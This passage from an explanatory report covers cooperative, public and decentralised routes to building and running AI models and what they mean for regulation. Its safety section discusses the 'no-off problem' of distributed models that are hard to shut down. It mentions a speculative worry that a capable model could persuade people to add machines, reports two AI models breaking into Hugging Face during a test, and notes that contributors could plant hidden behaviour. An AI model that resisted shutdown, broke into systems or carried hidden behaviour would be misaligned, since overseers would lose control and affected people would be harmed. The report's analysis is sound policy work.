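Customers can instead own the intermediary. Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, started the Inference Cooperative in September 2026. In *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den* (2026), he explains that inference suits a cooperative because its costs rise with use, so members don't have to raise much money first. With the help of an AI agent, he got a basic chat service running within a day or two using existing open-source tools. The cooperative gets its computing from outside providers and offers a choice between those with the best privacy and those with the greenest energy. Many of its models are Chinese and open-weight.

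The first charter gave Schneider all the power but required a change once there were 50 members. The cooperative reached that number in about a month, and its members agreed to a new charter. They can now adopt binding policies and dismiss him as general manager. Few AI services give their users comparable powers. Members also contribute code and suggest improvements.

Legally, the cooperative is a project of Metagov, a nonprofit research network that Schneider helps to lead. If members voted him out, they would presumably need Metagov to respect the result. Members can vote to switch models or providers, but they have no vote on what Moonshot puts in its next model or what a data centre charges. With so few members, the cooperative can't bargain for much yet, though Schneider hopes to demand higher standards as its purchasing power grows.

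He also advised the Public AI Inference Utility, which offers access to models from publicly funded builders such as the Swiss AI Initiative. Schneider calls it a consumer cooperative, while Civic Tech Field Guide's *Public AI Inference Utility* lists it as a nonprofit project with Metagov as its parent.

### Public supercomputers

Governments can pay for the training itself. Two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025, with weights and documented training data that anyone can use. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training it took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual estimate, thirteen times as much as Covenant-72B.

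The European consortium EUROPA, made up of the Italian company Domyn and two Fraunhofer research institutes, is preparing a larger model. The consortium won a place in an EU competition to build an open model with at least 400 billion weights that works in all 24 official EU languages. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes tests of a model with 952 billion weights on JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany. The tests measured speed and did not produce a finished model.

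The engineers raised the training speed from 90 to about 1,300 tokens a second per chip, using 384 chips. At that rate, training on 18 trillion tokens would take about 417 days. Ten such groups of chips could in theory finish in six weeks, but hundreds of projects share JUPITER, so EUROPA's progress will depend on how much time it gets. Much of the engineering dealt with the limits of the links between JUPITER's nodes, which give each chip about 25 gigabytes a second, 1,000 times the minimum download speed in Pluralis's open run.

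Officials choose who may train on a public computer, as the NSF once decided who could use its backbone, but the finished weights can still be released to everyone. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a German foundation, proposes judging such projects on a "gradient of publicness" that covers openness, governance and how well they serve public values. Training a model on a public computer and then publishing it would score well on openness, but it wouldn't by itself give the public a say in how the model works.

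Public money may also end up with the companies that governments want to depend on less. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) argue in *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* that even when European AI companies succeed, much of the value flows to American laboratories and cloud companies, and that more European funding won't change this on its own. JUPITER fits part of their argument, since Nvidia made its AI chips. But a published model stays available to Europeans whatever its suppliers do next, while rented access to a closed model may not.

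### Marin's public training run

Marin, which began at Stanford University in 2024, opens up the work as well as the result. Its largest model has 535 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for each token. It finished pre-training on 18 trillion tokens on 5 November 2026, according to Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*. That was nearly a month earlier than Open Athena, the nonprofit that employs Marin's full-time engineers, had expected. The run took about

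6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about five times the computation used to train Covenant-72B and a fortieth of the 10²⁶ operations that the largest training runs probably passed in 2025. The next stage is further training to make the model useful as an assistant and agent.

The team published its code, its choice of data and a live record of the loss. It also forecast the result from runs 300 times smaller, so everyone would have seen a failure. Its public records include mistakes that companies normally keep to themselves. In the month before the launch, the engineers found that an error in a calculation spread over several chips made roughly one step in 10,000 go wrong in about one run in ten. Other teams can now avoid the same error without paying to discover it.

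Outsiders can read all this, join the discussion and reuse the methods, but they don't supply the chips. The foundation of Jensen Huang and his wife, Lori, paid for the computing, on 768 Nvidia GB200s at the cloud company CoreWeave. About 80 days on that many chips is 1.5 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $10 million at Spheron's price for a B300, though such a large customer would probably pay less. Marin also needed ten full-time staff. Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that one employee had not been enough to look after an earlier run on borrowed machines.

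Marin depends on other people's data too. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) lists 152 open datasets as the starting point, but a handful of laboratories supplied most of the text. Good public material for reinforcement learning is much scarcer. Other new laboratories buy theirs privately, according to *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026), while Marin is limited to what it can publish. Its smaller model, Snowball, is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. A team this small still gives up considerable quality by being completely open.

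### The five kinds of stake compared

| Route | Use | Build on it | Supply | Earn | Govern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 | Anyone with the hardware or a host | Yes, but without the training data | Only the maker's chosen suppliers | Hosts and application makers | The maker |
| Permissionless inference network | Customers | Yes, through its service | Anyone with suitable machines | Suppliers, partly from new crypto tokens | Varies; on Bittensor, mainly keyholders and large investors |
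| Inference Cooperative | Members | Yes | Members give code; companies provide computing | Not its purpose | Members |
| Model from a public supercomputer | Anyone, once published | Yes, with data if published | Taxpayers and selected teams | Chip makers, paid staff and later users | Officials and selected teams |
| Marin | Anyone with the hardware | Yes, with code and data recipe | Donors give computing; outsiders can give ideas | Paid staff and later users | Marin's team, in public view |

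People can combine these routes. For example, a cooperative could run one of Marin's models on machines from a permissionless network. Its members would govern the service, the machines' owners would earn from it, and anyone could study how the model was made. Someone would still have to pay for the next training run.

### Donors, governments and companies that release weights

The Decentralization Research Center maps these alternatives and concludes that AI need not end up concentrated. Its evidence that such systems work outside chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training comes largely from the people who build and study them, and builders wrote its three case studies. They know their systems well, but they have reason to be hopeful. A system can also work and still be tiny. The Inference Cooperative shows that users can govern an AI service, but it has not yet reduced the share of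 the world's AI computing that five companies own.

The strongest open models come from companies that could stop releasing them. Moonshot and Amazon have commercial reasons to publish weights now, but those reasons may change if either company takes the lead. Existing copies would survive, but the public projects would have to build the successors, and Snowball's lag suggests they would struggle to make them as good.

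Nvidia has a steadier interest in open models, because the people who run them need chips. Its ties to open models also go beyond selling chips. Its chief executive's foundation paid for Marin's run, and in September 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the site where developers share more than three million models. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promises that the site will stay open to every model maker and won't require Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia broke that promise, people could copy the models to another site, but moving the 18 million users who look for them on Hugging Face would be harder.

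Marin has already changed its main source of computing once. Google donated the chips for its earlier models, and before the 2026 run the team had to adapt all its software to Nvidia chips. It could presumably switch again if another donor or a government were willing to pay.

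## What does open participation do to safety and regulation?

Most rules for advanced AI assume that regulators can find the computers that train a powerful model and the company responsible for it. Both are easy to find while a few firms train such models in huge data centres. Training a model across a network of strangers' machines would make both harder to find, although every such network so far has had somebody in charge.

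### Why regulators measure computing power

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so lawmakers often judge it by how much computation its training takes. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, so regulators can use a threshold to identify the ones that deserve closer scrutiny. Chips are also easier to govern than data or ideas. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that officials can detect large clusters and count the chips, owners can refuse people access, and only a few companies make the chips.

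The EU's AI Act has two thresholds for training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text or images normally counts as general-purpose. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The provider must also notify the Commission, test the model for dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

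The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

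Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the lower threshold but only about a twentieth of the higher one. Pluralis-8B is below both. Nobody knows how much computation went into Teutonic-I. Under the EU's guidelines, providers are expected to estimate their computation to within 30%, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists similar rules that several American states have passed or considered. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is hard to determine for a network that pays its contributors in new crypto tokens. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) relies on the fact that only five to ten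 American firms build frontier systems.

### Linked data centres and networks of strangers

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two developments that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation links several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and limited electricity at single sites will probably push more companies to do this. In decentralised training, many people contribute machines and no central body coordinates them. Both rely on methods such as DiLoCo, but they have very different consequences for regulators.

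| What regulators rely on | One company's linked data centres | A network of strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Visible hardware | Several large sites instead of one | Many smaller sites, perhaps in many countries |
| A responsible developer | The company | A coordinator, if there is one |
| A measurable training run | The company's records | Each participant may know only its own part |
| A way to stop the model | An order to the company | An order to the coordinator, or to every participant |

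Training a model across linked data centres changes little for regulation. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, say that only around a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even across several sites. The sites and the cables between them are also too big to build in secret. The article adds that reinforcement learning could weaken this argument, because it requires machines to exchange less data.

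Networks of strangers are a bigger problem for regulators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that frontier training happens in identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile", and warns that within a decade officials may no longer be able to detect the largest runs. It also reports an objection from the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, who regards AI computing as "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. A rule for every model would require that control, but a rule for the largest training runs needs to reach only the few organisations that can afford one.

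Epoch AI draws the narrower conclusion that enforcement can't reliably reach models small enough to train over the internet if it depends on finding large data centres. For now, the largest models that can be trained this way are far below the frontier, and Epoch AI doesn't expect the networks that train them to catch up this decade. Kryś and colleagues add that they expect export controls on chips to remain useful, because the new methods change where chips can be but not how many a developer needs.

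### The "no-off problem"

A company can stop its model by cutting the power to its servers. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, points out that a model spread across a network keeps running as long as the remaining machines hold at least one copy of every part. Suppose a model is split into seven parts and ten different machines hold each part. If half of the 70 machines, chosen at random, went offline, the chance that any part would lose all ten copies would be less than 1%, so the model would almost certainly keep running, though more slowly.

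Money makes the problem worse because the more valuable the model is, the more income its operators would lose by switching it off. For a shutdown to last, newcomers would have to turn down that income too. Long also worries that a very capable model could persuade people to add machines, though this is speculative.

Long describes one possible emergency brake. If a training run looked dangerous, outsiders could join it and spend heavily on bad contributions until it failed. This would work only if the network was poor at checking contributions, so better verification would weaken the brake. It would also have no effect on a model that had already finished training.

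In all the networks of 2026, someone could shut down the network or at least partly control it. Pluralis could have ended its run by turning off its own machines. Bittensor's keyholders can change who gets paid, though they can't switch off other people's machines. Kryś and colleagues also found no fully decentralised training protocol in 2025.

Covenant AI published the weights of Covenant-72B, so nobody can withdraw the model now. The same is true of Kimi K3, which one company trained. Kryś and colleagues consider published weights less of a problem than a network with no centre, because serving a strong model to many people still takes specialised chips, usually in large clusters where authorities can intervene. K3 would be far too slow on a network of home graphics cards, so authorities still have that point of control over the strongest open models.

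The problem therefore mostly concerns systems that developers hope to build. Pluralis wants a model that nobody can extract from its network, and Bittensor plans to limit its keyholders' power. If such projects succeed with much stronger models, those models will lack the controls that make today's versions fairly easy to stop. Long, whose company is working towards this, calls the no-off problem the most significant long-term risk of the approach.

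### Could a network be safer than a company?

Long nevertheless argues that these networks would reduce the danger overall. Everyone could see which data and methods went into a model, so outsiders could look for flaws without relying on the developer's account. Regulators currently depend on such accounts. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that OpenAI may have had no duty to report it, because it damaged no physical property.

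But the kind of network Long proposes would be only partly open. It would publish the recipe but divide the weights, so outside researchers couldn't examine the finished model directly. The public recipe also wouldn't show everything contributors did, since some could have planted hidden behaviour. Dividing the weights has one safety benefit over publishing them, because nobody could take a private copy and remove its safeguards. A company that keeps its weights secret offers the same protection and can also turn the model off.

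Long's political argument is stronger. People in most countries use models that other countries regulate, and they have no vote on those rules. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, eighteen months after Long's paper, was a clear example. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says it confirmed Europe's worries about depending on American models. A network would have been harder for Washington to shut down, but it would have been equally hard to shut down if the security concern had been justified.

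The remaining argument is that these models are too weak to matter for safety. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of tools already available. By that standard Covenant-72B adds almost no risk, since it performs about as well as a model Meta released in 2023. The Decentralization Research Center finds that most alternatives to concentrated AI fall outside the safety debate, which concerns a few frontier systems.

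This reassurance may not last, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 208 times the size of Covenant-72B's. At the slower rate, a run as small as Covenant-72B's could match it after

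ln 208 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.9 years

and at the faster rate after about 1.3 years, even if the networks never grew. Covenant-72B itself suggests that networks benefit more slowly. It used 57% as much computation as the 2023 model it roughly matched, whereas a threefold yearly improvement would have cut the requirement to less than a tenth.

Networks can also run open-weight models released by companies instead of training their own. The best of these models are only six to seven months behind closed ones on cybersecurity. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model with Mythos 5's hacking skills in December 2026 or January 2027. Defenders can use the months before then to fix software. But the gap only delays the danger, because a model that can help with a serious attack can still do so after a better one comes out. Most of this danger comes from companies that publish weights, and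 open training networks so far add little to it.

### Who would answer for harm?

The AI Act puts its duties on the "provider", the organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the European market under its own name. Offering the model for download counts as placing it on the market. If a group develops the model together, the provider is usually the group's coordinator or the group itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Covenant AI and Pluralis both fit this description reasonably well. A network with no coordinator would not, and a fine of 3% of turnover would have little effect on a group with no financial accounts. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle a dispute.

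Openness reduces these duties only slightly. The provider of a freely licensed model below the higher threshold can skip some paperwork but still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. A provider that charges for access loses the exemption, as Pluralis would under its plan. Above 10²⁵ FLOP there is no exemption. Providers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of losing human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It is hard to see how a network could do that without a way to stop its model, or how it could protect hardware in hundreds of strangers' buildings.

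The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, not the AI Act, governs compensation for victims, and member states must apply it by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't at fault, and now covers AI and other software, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025). Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that in June only about a third of the states had published draft laws.

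Suppose a company sells a health chatbot that uses a network's model, and the chatbot's bad advice injures a customer. The customer can sue the company because the directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. But if an anonymous person uses the same network to break into a hospital's computers, no company has deployed the model, so the hospital would have to find someone else to sue.

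The protocol's developers may have a defence, because the directive doesn't cover source code by itself. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied by its developers outside commercial activity, according to Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025). It is unclear whether a model is "outside commercial activity" if it is free to use but its makers earned crypto tokens for making it. Node operators have a different defence. An operator who holds one stage of a model performs part of every calculation and may never see the request, so a court would struggle to say what the operator did wrong.

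In the United States, liability for such harm is mostly a matter of state law, and cryptocurrency cases suggest what courts might do. In November 2024, a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed against Lido, a network governed by its token holders. He found that Lido could be a general partnership, and that investment firms that had helped run it could be liable as partners. The ruling was preliminary, but it should worry anyone with enough tokens to influence an AI network. The same month, an appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction the unchangeable programs behind Tornado Cash, a service for hiding crypto payments, because nobody could own them. Prosecutors had already charged two of the service's founders. American courts may therefore hold people responsible even when they can't act against the software itself, but they haven't settled how this applies to AI.

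### What regulators could do instead

Governments could put duties on the larger participants. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends thresholds for the memory and computing power of each cluster, along with chip tracking and protection for whistleblowers. A threshold low enough to include Covenant-72B's peers would also cover many university departments and small firms, so the duty would have to be light, perhaps no more than registration. To cover Pluralis's contributors, who needed only one graphics card each, governments would have to register ordinary computer owners, which would be very intrusive for little benefit.

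Regulators could also focus on deployment by requiring tests from anyone who offers a strong model to the public. This would work equally well for models trained by a company, on a supercomputer or over a network, and hosts that serve open models commercially are easy to find. It would not stop somebody from running a dangerous model privately. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it is too late to act once a model has been trained. A model that needed 10,000 or more chips to train may run on a few, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

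Barnett therefore wants governments to prepare to restrict training itself. Under the plan, governments would ban training runs above a set size, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and limit research that undermines these controls, including research on distributed training. Much of what Pluralis and Covenant AI do would become illegal. These restrictions might be justified if advanced AI threatens human survival, as the institute believes. They would also give governments, and any companies they allowed to continue, far more control over AI than they have now.

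Political leaders have asked for less in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an appeal led by Finland and Norway and released on 21 September. It calls on companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release, and on governments to agree common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also proposes that UN members explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when models reach dangerous levels of ability. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the first version, but nobody from the United States or China did. Finland's communications minister said a UN summit in Barbados on 23 November had heeded the call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

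Thresholds based on a model's abilities suit networks better than thresholds based on computation, because evaluators can test a model without knowing where it was trained. But the call depends on a company that will submit the model before release and can hold it back if it fails. It includes no plan for a model whose contributors can all see that it has failed but keep running it anyway.

Komaitis agrees that independent testing is essential but doubts that a single global institution should run it. He prefers a network of national and regional institutes that use comparable methods and share their findings. His best example is internet security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted much of the internet, and the response was chaotic. A coordination centre followed, but it did not become a world authority; countries, companies and universities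 set up their own response teams, and in 1990 some of them founded a forum, FIRST, to exchange information. An AI institute in Nairobi could likewise notice problems with local languages or public services that evaluators in Silicon Valley would miss.

This is a good plan for finding problems, and open models would make that easier because an institute can test published weights without asking a company for access. Fixing the problems is harder. Response teams could usually count on network owners to install a repair because the owners wanted to be safe themselves, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it will not install a safer version.

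The internet's institutions also had a much easier job. They agreed on protocols and kept networks from using the same address, but they didn't have to decide whether a capability was too dangerous to release. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is a very different technology and leaves binding rules to governments. His institutes could warn a government about a dangerous model, but the government would still need a company, host or network operator it could order to stop.
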